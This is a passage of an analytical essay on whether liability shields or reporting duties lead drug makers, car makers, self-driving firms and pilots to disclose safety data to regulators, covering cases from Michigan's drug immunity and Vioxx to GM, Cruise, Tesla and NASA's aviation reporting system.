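The federal appeals court in New York read Buckman differently. In *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2006), it allowed Michigan patients to proceed with their Rezulin lawsuits, which judges had consolidated in New York. Judge Calabresi reasoned that the patients were suing over ordinary wrongs, such as defective design, and raised fraud on the FDA only to answer the company's defence. He also doubted that the exception would lead companies to flood the FDA with information. Juries in ordinary drug cases may already hear evidence that a company misled the agency, so companies already have reason to send it plenty of information.

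The company appealed with the support of the U.S. Department of Justice, which argued that juries would have to guess what the FDA would have done with the missing information, and that the parties would demand documents and testimony from the agency on that question. The argument has some force, but the difficulty arose largely because Michigan made immunity depend on whether the drug would have stayed on the market. Juries would have had to speculate less if the exception had depended only on whether the company knowingly withheld important safety data.

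In March 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court split four to four in *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Kent* (2008), which left the New York ruling in place without giving reasons. KFF Health News' *Supreme Court Divided in Decision in Product Liability Case* reported that Chief Justice Roberts had stepped aside, presumably because he owned shares in Pfizer, which had bought Rezulin's maker. The law firm McGuireWoods' *Supreme Court Deadlock on Whether Michigan “Fraud-on-the-FDA” Exception is Pre-empted Under Buckman* (2008) noted that the decision set no precedent. The Rezulin plaintiffs could go ahead in New York, but Garcia still bound patients who sued in federal court in Michigan.

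### What an unenforceable condition is worth

Garcia sharply weakens the incentive to disclose. In the earlier example, silence cost the developer $50 million and disclosure with full immunity cost $20 million. Now suppose that plaintiffs also need a formal FDA finding of fraud, and that the agency makes one in a tenth of the cases they would otherwise win. The expected cost of silence falls to $5 million, so the developer keeps quiet. Disclosure would be the cheaper choice only if the agency made a finding in more than 40 per cent of those cases.

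There are reasons to think findings are rarer than that. Witnesses told Michigan's senators that intentional misrepresentation is hard to prove, and that federal agencies hesitate to pursue it because a conviction could bar the company from selling to Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programmes. The agency also has to know about the concealment, which was the original problem. A patient's lawyers might find the missing study in discovery, but under Garcia they would first need the FDA's finding to get past the immunity.

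Troy thought that the federal penalties were enough and that the Sixth Circuit's rule would keep out abusive lawsuits. He cited Endovascular Technologies, a device maker that pleaded guilty to ten felonies and agreed to pay $92.4 million over accusations that it had covered up thousands of malfunctions in a device for treating aneurysms. The case shows that prosecutors sometimes punish concealment severely, but it also suggests that a company can hide a lot before they do. The penalty would have been the same in a state where the company had no immunity to lose.

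A milder law in Texas has the same problem. It presumes that a drug's warnings were adequate if the FDA approved them, but a plaintiff can rebut this by showing that the company withheld important information from the agency. In *Lofton v. McNeil Consumer & Specialty Pharmaceuticals*, Judge Jones (2012) ruled for the Fifth Circuit that Buckman blocks this rebuttal unless the FDA has found fraud. The family in that case blamed the painkiller Motrin for a fatal skin reaction. The FDA had already considered an accusation that makers of such painkillers had withheld data, and said it had no evidence that they had. The Fifth Circuit has since applied the rule to a plaintiff who did not allege that the FDA had found fraud.

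New Jersey law barred punitive damages for approved drugs unless the company had knowingly withheld required information from the FDA. In 2006 a jury found that Merck had done so with its painkiller Vioxx and awarded $9 million in punitive damages to a man who had suffered a heart attack. A state appeals court struck out the punitive award two years later, relying on Buckman.

### The repeal, and why Michigan is a poor test

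Michigan's legislators tried for years to undo the immunity. By 2009, one bill had passed the state house but stalled in the senate, according to MTLR's *Tweaking the Regulatory Compliance Defense* (2009), a post on a Michigan law journal's site. The repeal was signed in December 2023, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Celebrates Bill Signing for Drug Immunity Repeal* (2023), and took effect on 13 February 2024. It does not revive claims for injuries suffered while the immunity was in force.

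Supporters of repeal pointed mainly to money that Michigan had lost. Courts dismissed Michigan men from litigation over Risperdal, an antipsychotic that had caused some male patients to grow breasts, while plaintiffs elsewhere won a settlement. The state also tried to recover $20 million that it said its Medicaid programme had spent on Vioxx because Merck had misrepresented the drug's safety. The immunity barred that claim, even though the state alleged the kind of dishonesty that the withholding exception was supposed to punish. Opponents of repeal wanted to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that an approved drug was safe.

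The Michigan Legislature's analysis contains no evidence about whether companies told the FDA more or less while the immunity lasted, and any difference would have been hard to detect. A drug company files one set of reports for the whole country. Michigan has about 3 per cent of the US population, so its immunity removed only a small part of a company's liability, while the developer in the earlier example needed relief from more than 85 per cent of its liability before it would disclose. Even an exception that courts enforced strictly would probably have had little effect on a national company. Michigan's experience is a useful warning about how to draft a condition, but it does not show whether a well-drafted one would work.

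### Protection that a company has to earn

Federal law offers a defence that requires a company to prove it was candid with the FDA. The defence grew out of *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a case brought by a woman who lost part of an arm after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The manufacturer argued that it could not have given a stronger warning because the FDA had approved the existing label. The Supreme Court disagreed, because companies may strengthen a warning when they learn something new. The manufacturer could therefore avoid liability under state law only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change. Troy had earlier objected that companies seldom use this power and normally consult the agency first.

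The Court explained what counts as clear evidence in a case about Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019) recounts that Merck asked the FDA in 2008 for permission to mention a type of thigh fracture on the label. The agency rejected Merck's proposed warning, and patients with fractures later sued. SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019) summarises the ruling, which requires a company to show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve one. A judge decides whether the company has shown this.

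This is a much better incentive than Michigan's. Under Garcia, an injured person had to produce a federal finding of fraud, whereas here the company loses its defence if it cannot show what it disclosed. A company with worrying data benefits from sending them to the FDA with a proposed warning, because an approved warning protects patients and reduces later claims, and the company can use a refusal in its defence. Under the decision, judges also have to examine whether a company's disclosures were complete. Buckman had kept that task from state juries, but courts can evidently do it when the question arises under federal law.

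However, the reward applies only to claims about warnings, and only when the FDA has declined to act. A company gets no immunity for harm already done if its results are alarming enough to make the agency demand a warning or withdraw the drug. A company holding such results would weigh the risk of lost sales and lawsuits, much as Bayer must have done.

Makers of generic drugs, which fill most US prescriptions, don't have to earn their liability protection. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Supreme Court held in 2011 and 2013 that federal law preempts most claims about a generic's warnings or design, because a generic must carry the same label as the original brand. These companies must still report adverse events, but failing to do so exposes them to little liability.

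Congress tied liability protection more directly to honesty with regulators in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which it passed when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business. People who believe a vaccine has injured them must apply to a no-fault compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose, before they can sue the manufacturer. If they sue, a manufacturer that complied with federal requirements does not have to pay punitive damages, and courts presume that its warnings were adequate. It loses both protections if it committed fraud or intentionally and wrongfully withheld safety or effectiveness information from the government, before or after approval.

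Because this exception is in a federal statute, a court that applies it is carrying out Congress's instructions, and Buckman's objection to state interference falls away. No agency finding is necessary. The weakness is in how little a dishonest manufacturer would lose. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the Act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective, and withholding does not bring those claims back. (A later law on emergency countermeasures, such as pandemic vaccines, goes further and allows damages suits only for willful misconduct.)

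Companies object that plaintiffs will exploit any exception to a liability shield. Troy gave the example of families who avoided the vaccine fund by blaming thimerosal, a preservative, instead of the vaccine. But those families were disputing what the Act covered, and did not need to allege that anyone had withheld data.

### Medical devices: a shield with no condition

The shield for medical devices is national and has no exception for companies that withhold information from the FDA. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state damages claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most rigorous review. The protection doesn't cover devices that the agency clears because they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, as the bone screws were. Premarket approval involves far more scrutiny than that kind of clearance.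 Applicants must submit all known reports on the device's safety and effectiveness, and in the 1980s the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application, a figure the Court cited in *Buckman*.

The shield therefore covers the devices on which the FDA initially receives the most data, but it gives manufacturers no additional reason to be frank afterwards. They must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the agency, but they do not automatically lose the shield if they fail to do so.

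Injured patients have sued over the failure to report. They argue that state law required the company to warn of the danger, that reporting to the FDA was one way to do so, and that a report would have alerted their doctors. The Fifth Circuit accepted such a claim in *Hughes v. Boston Scientific* (2011), as did the Ninth Circuit in *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013). The Eighth and Eleventh Circuits have treated similar claims as attempts to police fraud on the FDA, which *Buckman* forbids. Arizona's highest court later undercut *Stengel* by holding that Arizona law imposes no duty to warn patients through the FDA.

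Where courts allow these claims, manufacturers have a reason to report even though they are immune from most other lawsuits. A patient still has to prove that a report would have reached the doctor in time and changed the treatment, which is difficult when it would have been one of many thousands. If courts reject the claims, only the FDA can penalize a manufacturer for not reporting. Because courts disagree, researchers could compare manufacturers' injury reports before and after each ruling, but most device makers sell nationally, which would make this comparison less clear too.

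### What lawsuits found in company files

The evidence so far is mostly legal rules and the incentives they ought to create. Court documents show more directly what companies withheld when they had no shield or only a partial one.

The most detailed example concerns Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in September 2004 because a clinical trial had confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from lawsuits over the drug to reconstruct how Merck had reported deaths in two earlier trials. In April 2001 the company's own analysis counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients assigned Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 assigned a placebo. Three months later Merck sent the FDA an analysis that left out most deaths occurring after patients had stopped taking the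 pills. It counted 29 deaths in the Vioxx group and 17 in the placebo group. Psaty and Kronmal found that Merck had not given the FDA the more worrying analysis promptly. Merck rejected their criticism.

Merck disclosed the trials and reported a higher number of deaths on Vioxx, but it withheld the calculation that made the difference look largest. A safe harbour that required companies only to submit their trials would have protected Merck.

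GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of the antidepressant Paxil, gave the FDA its trials in children and adolescents, but had recorded some suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". The danger became clear only after the agency's reviewers asked what the term covered. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company for concealing unfavourable trials from doctors. The complaint quoted an internal document about managing the release of the data to limit commercial damage. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing, paid $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials.

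Both companies withheld information while they were exposed to lawsuits almost everywhere in the United States, so liability does not guarantee candour. Fear of liability may even have contributed, although the Paxil document suggests the motive was sales. But discovery in a lawsuit brought the Vioxx analysis to light. A shield that ends cases before discovery would have to prompt a good deal of voluntary disclosure to replace what regulators and doctors learn from litigation. Supporters of Michigan's repeal also described lawsuits as a source of information for the FDA.

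Research on liability exemptions has tended to look at outcomes other than what companies tell regulators. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, argued that when an agency already sets the level of safety, liability may raise prices and reduce access without making products safer. Even if this is right, it doesn't show whether exempt companies are frank with the agency, because neither a product's price nor its injury rate shows what its maker disclosed. The argument also assumes that the agency can set the right level of safety, which it can do only with good information.

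### Would limited liability buy more research?

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, compulsory disclosure discourages testing because bad results reduce a company's sales. Cahoy's *Medical Product Information Incentives and the Transparency Paradox* (2007) had already made a similar argument about legal damages after Vioxx, when critics were demanding more openness about clinical trials. Many studies of a drug already on sale are voluntary. New disclosure rules, such as compulsory registration and reporting of trials, make plaintiffs more likely to see bad results, so a company might rationally run fewer voluntary trials.

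Cahoy proposed limiting tort liability for companies that disclose in good time. He modelled the limit on a rule of evidence that generally bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove the defendant's fault. Without that rule, people might hesitate to repair dangerous things, and Cahoy hoped that a narrow version of it would make companies more willing to study dangerous drugs. He considered broad FDA preemption second-best because it is less closely aimed at producing information.

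Cahoy's proposal has an advantage over Michigan's statute because a company would get the benefit by producing and disclosing a study. In Michigan, a company had immunity from the day of approval, whether or not it ran another trial. If companies that learned nothing remained fully exposed to liability, Cahoy's version would reward research as the earlier model requires.

Vioxx itself fits the paradox less well. The trial that ended its sales tested whether the drug could prevent growths in the colon, which would have given Merck a new use to sell. Companies run many trials for such commercial reasons, and they cannot easily avoid noticing heart attacks among the participants. Liability is more likely to discourage a study whose only purpose is to look for harm, although Bayer did commission such a study when it had hospital records reviewed.

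Damages may also be a smaller part of the deterrent than Cahoy's argument implies. By March 2007 Merck had won nine Vioxx lawsuits and lost five, and one jury had just awarded $47.5 million. Later that year it agreed to settle most of the remaining claims for $4.85 billion. Vioxx had been bringing in about $2.5 billion a year, so two years of lost sales came to roughly as much as the settlement. Even with a promise of immunity, Merck would have had a strong reason to avoid bad news about the drug.

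The law has also changed since Cahoy wrote. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on the market, so the agency no longer has to rely on companies to volunteer them. But it can use that power only if it has some reason to suspect a risk, and the first hint often comes from the company. Cahoy's bargain would therefore be most useful before the FDA knows enough to order a study.

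## What makes car makers and self-driving firms hand over safety data?

A car maker in the United States can put a new model on sale without showing a regulator any test results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for brakes, seat belts, airbags and other equipment, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them. The agency buys and tests some cars after they go on sale, but it does not approve designs in advance as the FDA approves drugs. It learns about most dangers from crashes, complaints and whatever manufacturers report.

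Certification does not protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. Under the U.S. vehicle safety statute, meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the judge-made law behind most damages claims. Congress thus rejected a general compliance defence for cars, though the courts later allowed a limited one.

### When a federal standard blocks a lawsuit

Alexis Geier was badly hurt in 1992 when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she sued Honda for leaving one out. The federal standard at the time required manufacturers to put automatic protection in a growing share of their cars, but let them choose between airbags and other devices, such as belts that fastened themselves.

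In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Geier by five votes to four. The justices agreed that the statute's preemption clause did not bar her claim. Untereiner (2011) explains in *Supreme Court Rejects Implied Preemption Defense Concerning Imposition of State Tort Liability* that they read the clause's reference to state "safety standards" as excluding damages suits. But the majority held that a lawsuit could still be preempted if it conflicted with the aims of a federal rule. Regulators had wanted a mix of devices, introduced gradually, and a duty to install airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

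Manufacturers could now argue that any standard offering a choice of equipment protected them, whichever option they chose. Mazda made this argument after Thanh Williamson died in a minivan crash. She had been wearing a lap belt in an inner rear seat, where the federal standard allowed either that or a lap-and-shoulder belt. In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011), the Court voted 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog, to let her family's claim proceed. Regulators had allowed lap belts largely because shoulder belts cost more, and giving manufacturers a choice was not itself an important safety goal.

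Neither ruling depended on what the manufacturer had told NHTSA. Honda won because of a policy the government had adopted in 1984, and it would have won even if it had withheld all its crash test data. Merck, by contrast, had to show that it had fully informed the FDA before it could use the federal defence in the Fosamax litigation. Preemption after *Geier* was therefore sometimes valuable to car makers, but it gave them no reason to share test data.

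### Early warnings after the Firestone recall

Congress turned to compulsory reporting in 2000, after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths in the United States. Ford had already been replacing tyres in several other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, without telling the agency.

The Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act led to a system of early-warning reports. Every three months, larger manufacturers list the claims and notices they have received that attribute a death or injury to a possible defect. They also report the numbers of warranty claims, consumer complaints, property damage claims and field reports, which are accounts of problems from dealers, fleet owners and the company's own staff. Manufacturers break these figures down by model and component, so an analyst can notice,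 say, a sudden rise in steering complaints. They must also report safety recalls abroad. The early-warning reports do not have to include the results of manufacturers' own crash tests or simulations, although NHTSA can demand these in an investigation.

The Act contains a very narrow safe harbour. Someone who deliberately misleads the agency about a defect that has caused death or serious injury can go to prison for up to 15 years. They escape the criminal penalty if they did not know, when they misled the agency, that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident, and if they correct the report within a reasonable time, which NHTSA set at 30 days. The provision does not reduce damages or civil fines, and it does not stop plaintiffs from using the corrected report. It gives an employee who has just filed a false report a reason to correct it quickly, but gives a company little reason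 to reveal an old problem.

Compliance was patchy. In January 2015, Honda agreed to pay $70 million, partly for leaving 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its reports over about eleven years. It blamed data entry and coding errors. That December, Fiat Chrysler accepted a penalty of the same size for under-reporting. The Transportation Department's inspector general found the same year that manufacturers had wide discretion over how to categorise incidents and that NHTSA did little to check their reports. Honda's omissions lasted so long partly because this lack of checking made it easy to misreport, whether by accident or on purpose.

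### General Motors and the ignition switch

By 2005, engineers at General Motors knew that the ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt could slip out of position if a driver's knee or a heavy key ring knocked it. The engine then cut out, the power steering failed and the airbags would not inflate. GM approved a stronger switch in 2006 but kept the old part number, which made the change hard to trace.

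NHTSA had some of the evidence. In 2007 one of its officials proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and a related model, citing complaints, field reports and four fatal crashes. Colleagues saw no clear trend and decided against it. The agency had reports of the airbag failures but lacked GM's knowledge of the switch, although it might have found the connection if it had been more persistent.

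Only a lawsuit revealed the changed part. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents sued GM. An engineer working for them compared switches from different years and found that the newer ones were harder to turn. GM settled the case in September 2013 and in February 2014 began a recall that eventually covered about 2.6 million cars.

GM at first linked the switch to 13 deaths. Its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, and paid out about $595 million. Besides the $35 million regulatory fine that Viscusi reported, GM paid $900 million in September 2015 to resolve a federal criminal case. It admitted failing to tell NHTSA about the deadly defect from the spring of 2012 until the recall, although the rules required it to report such defects within five working days. Prosecutors agreed to defer the charges and later dropped them.

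The criminal payment greatly raises the expected cost of not disclosing in the earlier example. With the same one-in-ten chance of discovery, penalties of $935 million add $93.5 million to that cost, still well below the $170 million needed to make the imaginary developer disclose without a safe harbour. Congress raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations to $105 million at the end of 2015, but a fine of that size adds only $10.5 million at the same chance of discovery.

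### Crash reports from automated vehicles

From 2017, NHTSA invited developers of automated vehicles to publish safety self-assessments. Many of these were promotional, describing testing in general terms and giving few figures. In June 2021, NHTSA began requiring developers to provide information under Standing General Order 2021-01.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A company had to report a serious crash within a day of learning about it if the system had been running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies reported less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. Companies that didn't comply could be fined more than $20,000 a day.

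In the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the driver-assistance crashes, but this does not show that its system was the most dangerous. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas many other manufacturers hear about a crash only if a customer complains. Because the order applies to crashes a company knows about, a company that collects less data has less to report. Wagner's chemical makers gained a stronger version of this advantage by not testing.

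NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Since June, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle was towed. They must file monthly reports of minor crashes only if property damage exceeds $1,000. But in August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla for submitting some reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

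The public sees less than NHTSA does because a company can claim confidentiality for the software version, for whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and for the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely claimed all three, while Waymo, which runs robotaxis, has generally allowed its written accounts to be published. Outsiders can therefore count Tesla's crashes but often cannot tell what its system did wrong.

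### Cruise's incomplete account

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. When its staff met regulators the next day, they tried to play a video of the whole event, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and they did not describe what it would have shown. According to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise had hired, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership, an adversarial attitude to government and a preoccupation with correcting press reports that the robotaxi had caused the accident. It did not find that managers had set out to deceive regulators.

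California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

These payments come to about $2.1 million, a trivial sum for a company in which GM had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, although it also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. The threat of suspension had not made Cruise candid, but other robotaxi firms probably learned more from how quickly it was punished than from the fines. NHTSA has no equivalent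 power over ordinary cars because it doesn't issue permits for them.

### A crash record that emerged in court

The *Benavides* case against Tesla began with a crash in Florida in April 2019, two years before the reporting order. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S and had bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

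Police and the victims' lawyers wanted the car's record of the seconds before impact. Tesla said it did not have the key data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert for the plaintiffs later recovered the data from the car's computer, with help from a hacker, and that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla told the court that it had made mistakes in handling the data but had not hidden it.

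A federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible that month. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They argued that excessive awards hold back useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems had died in committee in March.

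As with Vioxx, a lawsuit brought out safety data, but the plaintiffs needed years, money and unusual technical skill to obtain one car's record. In another Florida case, Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old who died asked a judge to punish Tesla for allegedly refusing to hand over records of underbody impact tests. Evidence from lawsuits also arrives late, and a settlement can keep it from the public.

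### Britain's approach

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 reduces the liability of the person in the car and makes it a crime for the company to mislead the regulator. Someone sitting behind the wheel while an authorised vehicle drives itself cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, including for dangerous driving. Under a 2018 act, the vehicle's insurer compensates people injured while the vehicle is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

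Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. That company commits an offence if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it had to provide. The maximum sentence is longer if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result, and individual managers can also face prosecution. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, and California used a state version of this last power against Cruise.

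The immunity benefits the user, so it gives the company no direct reason to disclose anything. It may help indirectly, since a user who does not fear prosecution has less reason to lie about what happened. The Act also creates inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to improve safety without assigning blame. But the government did not expect the full scheme to be running until the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the threat of prosecution makes companies more forthcoming.

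### The bills before Congress

Congress has argued for years over a similar exchange of liability protection for oversight but has not passed one. Fortune (2017) reported in September that Senate aides were negotiating over language in a self-driving bill that could preempt some state lawsuits. That bill failed, and the main proposals of 2026 differ widely in how they treat damages claims.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) comes closest to trading preemption for safety data. Under its January 2026 discussion draft, a state could not ban an automated vehicle if the manufacturer had developed a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The safety case would have to cover hazard analyses, test methods and the criteria for judging the system's performance, and NHTSA would receive it on request. The draft expressly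 preserves common-law liability, so the company would gain access to every state's roads but no protection from damages.

This has weaknesses as a way of obtaining test data. Preemption depends on the manufacturer writing a safety case, which it keeps until NHTSA asks for it. The bill makes no exception to preemption for manufacturers that withhold results, though a state could argue that a safety case without the bad results does not meet the bill's definition. The draft would also stop states from requiring manufacturers to send them crash data, and would offer them access to a federal database instead. Companies would have at least 20 days to report a crash, compared with five for the most serious ones now. But they would have to report how many miles their vehicles had driven, and without that figure it is hard to judge risk from a count of crashes.

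The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told Congress that the draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already did and let manufacturers hide the details. A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) noted in June that the full committee had still not reached a bipartisan agreement on the bill. The committee had meanwhile advanced a separate vehicle safety bill with no major provisions on automated vehicles.

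The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transportation bill that covers self-driving trucks and buses, got further, passing another House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May. It too would require a safety case, and it would make most of the existing crash-reporting duties permanent for these vehicles. Manufacturers would take on more responsibility in return for very little preemption. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that the maker of a fully automated truck would normally assume the duties of a human driver and, in the law firm's view, would be treated as the driver for liability purposes. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to reject the bill in mid-November.

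The broadest protection is in two bills introduced on 6 August, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026) and its U.S. Senate companion. Their stated purpose is to prohibit common-law liability for failing to build or equip a vehicle beyond what federal standards require. *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* (Guthrie, 2026) reports that the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, supports the idea. Such a rule would block claims like the Williamson family's, and the stated purpose includes no requirement that manufacturers supply safety data in return. The rule's effect on a case like *Benavides* is less clear, because NHTSA has no performance standard for systems like Autopilot that Tesla could have claimed to meet.

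### Did duties or protection bring out the data?

US regulators received most of their safety data because the law required companies to provide it. The best evidence is from 2021, when NHTSA ordered developers of automated vehicles to report crashes. Before the order it had a collection of brochures, and within a year it had hundreds of crash reports. The order and the threat of fines are the obvious explanation, since NHTSA offered developers no protection from damages before or after the order. The option of confidentiality may have made companies less resistant. Tesla's use of it suggests that companies value it, but Waymo reported its crashes while using it much less.

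Reporting duties were less successful at getting companies to disclose the most damaging facts. GM, Honda and Cruise all left out information they were legally required to report. Stronger penalties might have helped, but more checking would have too, because a large fine does little to deter a company that expects nobody to compare its reports with its files.

The potential effect of protection is harder to judge, because the car industry has hardly tried it. The TREAD Act's safe harbour is too narrow to be a fair test, and *Geier* protected manufacturers whether or not they were candid. Immunity from damages would probably not have changed Cruise's behaviour, because the company was preoccupied with the press. If Honda's explanation is correct, immunity would not have fixed its coding errors either.

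A safe harbour might more plausibly have worked at GM. Its lawyers were settling claims over Cobalt crashes while the company delayed a recall, and an offer of reduced liability for prompt disclosure might have helped anyone inside who wanted to tell NHTSA make their case. The offer would have had to outweigh the cost of recalling millions of cars and the damage to GM's reputation. It would also have had to depend on disclosure, because if GM had been immune without reporting the defect, the Meltons' lawsuit could have ended before their engineer compared the switches.

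## Do people report more when the report itself is protected?

A reporting privilege would not have stopped a lawsuit like the Meltons', because it protects only the report or the person who files it. Aviation has the longest experience with this kind of protection. In one case, the regulator offered it, counted the reports for four years and then withdrew it.

### The near-collision study of 1968

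The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had encouraged pilots since 1959 to report near collisions in the air. It believed that many stayed quiet because they feared punishment for breaking a rule, and that some who did report left out useful details. For its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA therefore promised that if anyone involved in a near collision reported it, the agency would take no action against any of the people involved, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. It would also keep the names and details from the public if the person reporting asked in writing. The promise did not affect private claims for damages.

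The study was supposed to last one year, but in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) the FAA extended the immunity to the end of 1971 to measure the effect of its safety changes. It then let the policy end because later data had confirmed the first year's findings, according to the official chronology quoted in a blog post, Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the FAA told pilots that the immunity was over, but that it still wanted their reports and would respond with corrections rather than discipline.

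Pilots largely stopped reporting in 1972. The FAA recorded 231 reports that year, down 86 per cent from an average of 1,620 a year from 1968 to 1971, according to McKenzie and Shughart's *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*.

Some of the fall may be due to incomplete counting. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, explained that before 1985 the FAA's database included only reports its inspectors had investigated, and that some never reached headquarters. When the agency recounted the reports for 1984, the total rose from 299 to 589. If the 1972 figure was too low by the same proportion, the true number was about 455, which is still 72 per cent below the earlier average. The FAA also cancelled its special reporting form when the immunity ended, and pilots no longer had a well-publicised study to contribute to. These changes make it impossible to say exactly how much the immunity increased reporting,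 but a drop this large is hard to explain without the loss of immunity, which the FAA's informal assurance about discipline evidently did not make up for.

The figures are a better measure of pilots' willingness to report than of danger. Pilots judged for themselves what counted as a near collision, with no minimum distance, and the FAA found no correlation between the number of reports and actual collisions.

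### Why the reports go to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

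The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 that offered a limited waiver of penalties, but it got little response. Pilots' groups distrusted the agency, partly because they thought it had manipulated or left out data from a near-collision study. In April 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System received about ten times as many reports as its predecessor (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). It received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to the summary *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

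Both the old and new programmes offered a waiver, so much of the increase probably came from changing who received the reports. The FAA probably also encouraged reporting by persuading the main pilots' and controllers' organisations to recommend the new system, and by agreeing to leave airline names and aircraft models out of the database.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens when a pilot reports an incident to NASA, such as flying at the wrong altitude. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may telephone the pilot for more detail. They then remove anything that could identify the pilot, return the part of the form with the pilot's name and the date, and destroy the original. The most useful reports go into a public database. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. In one early case, two pilots reported that controllers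 at Las Vegas had sent them towards high ground at 3,500 feet. One of them learned that the minimum safe altitude in the area was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

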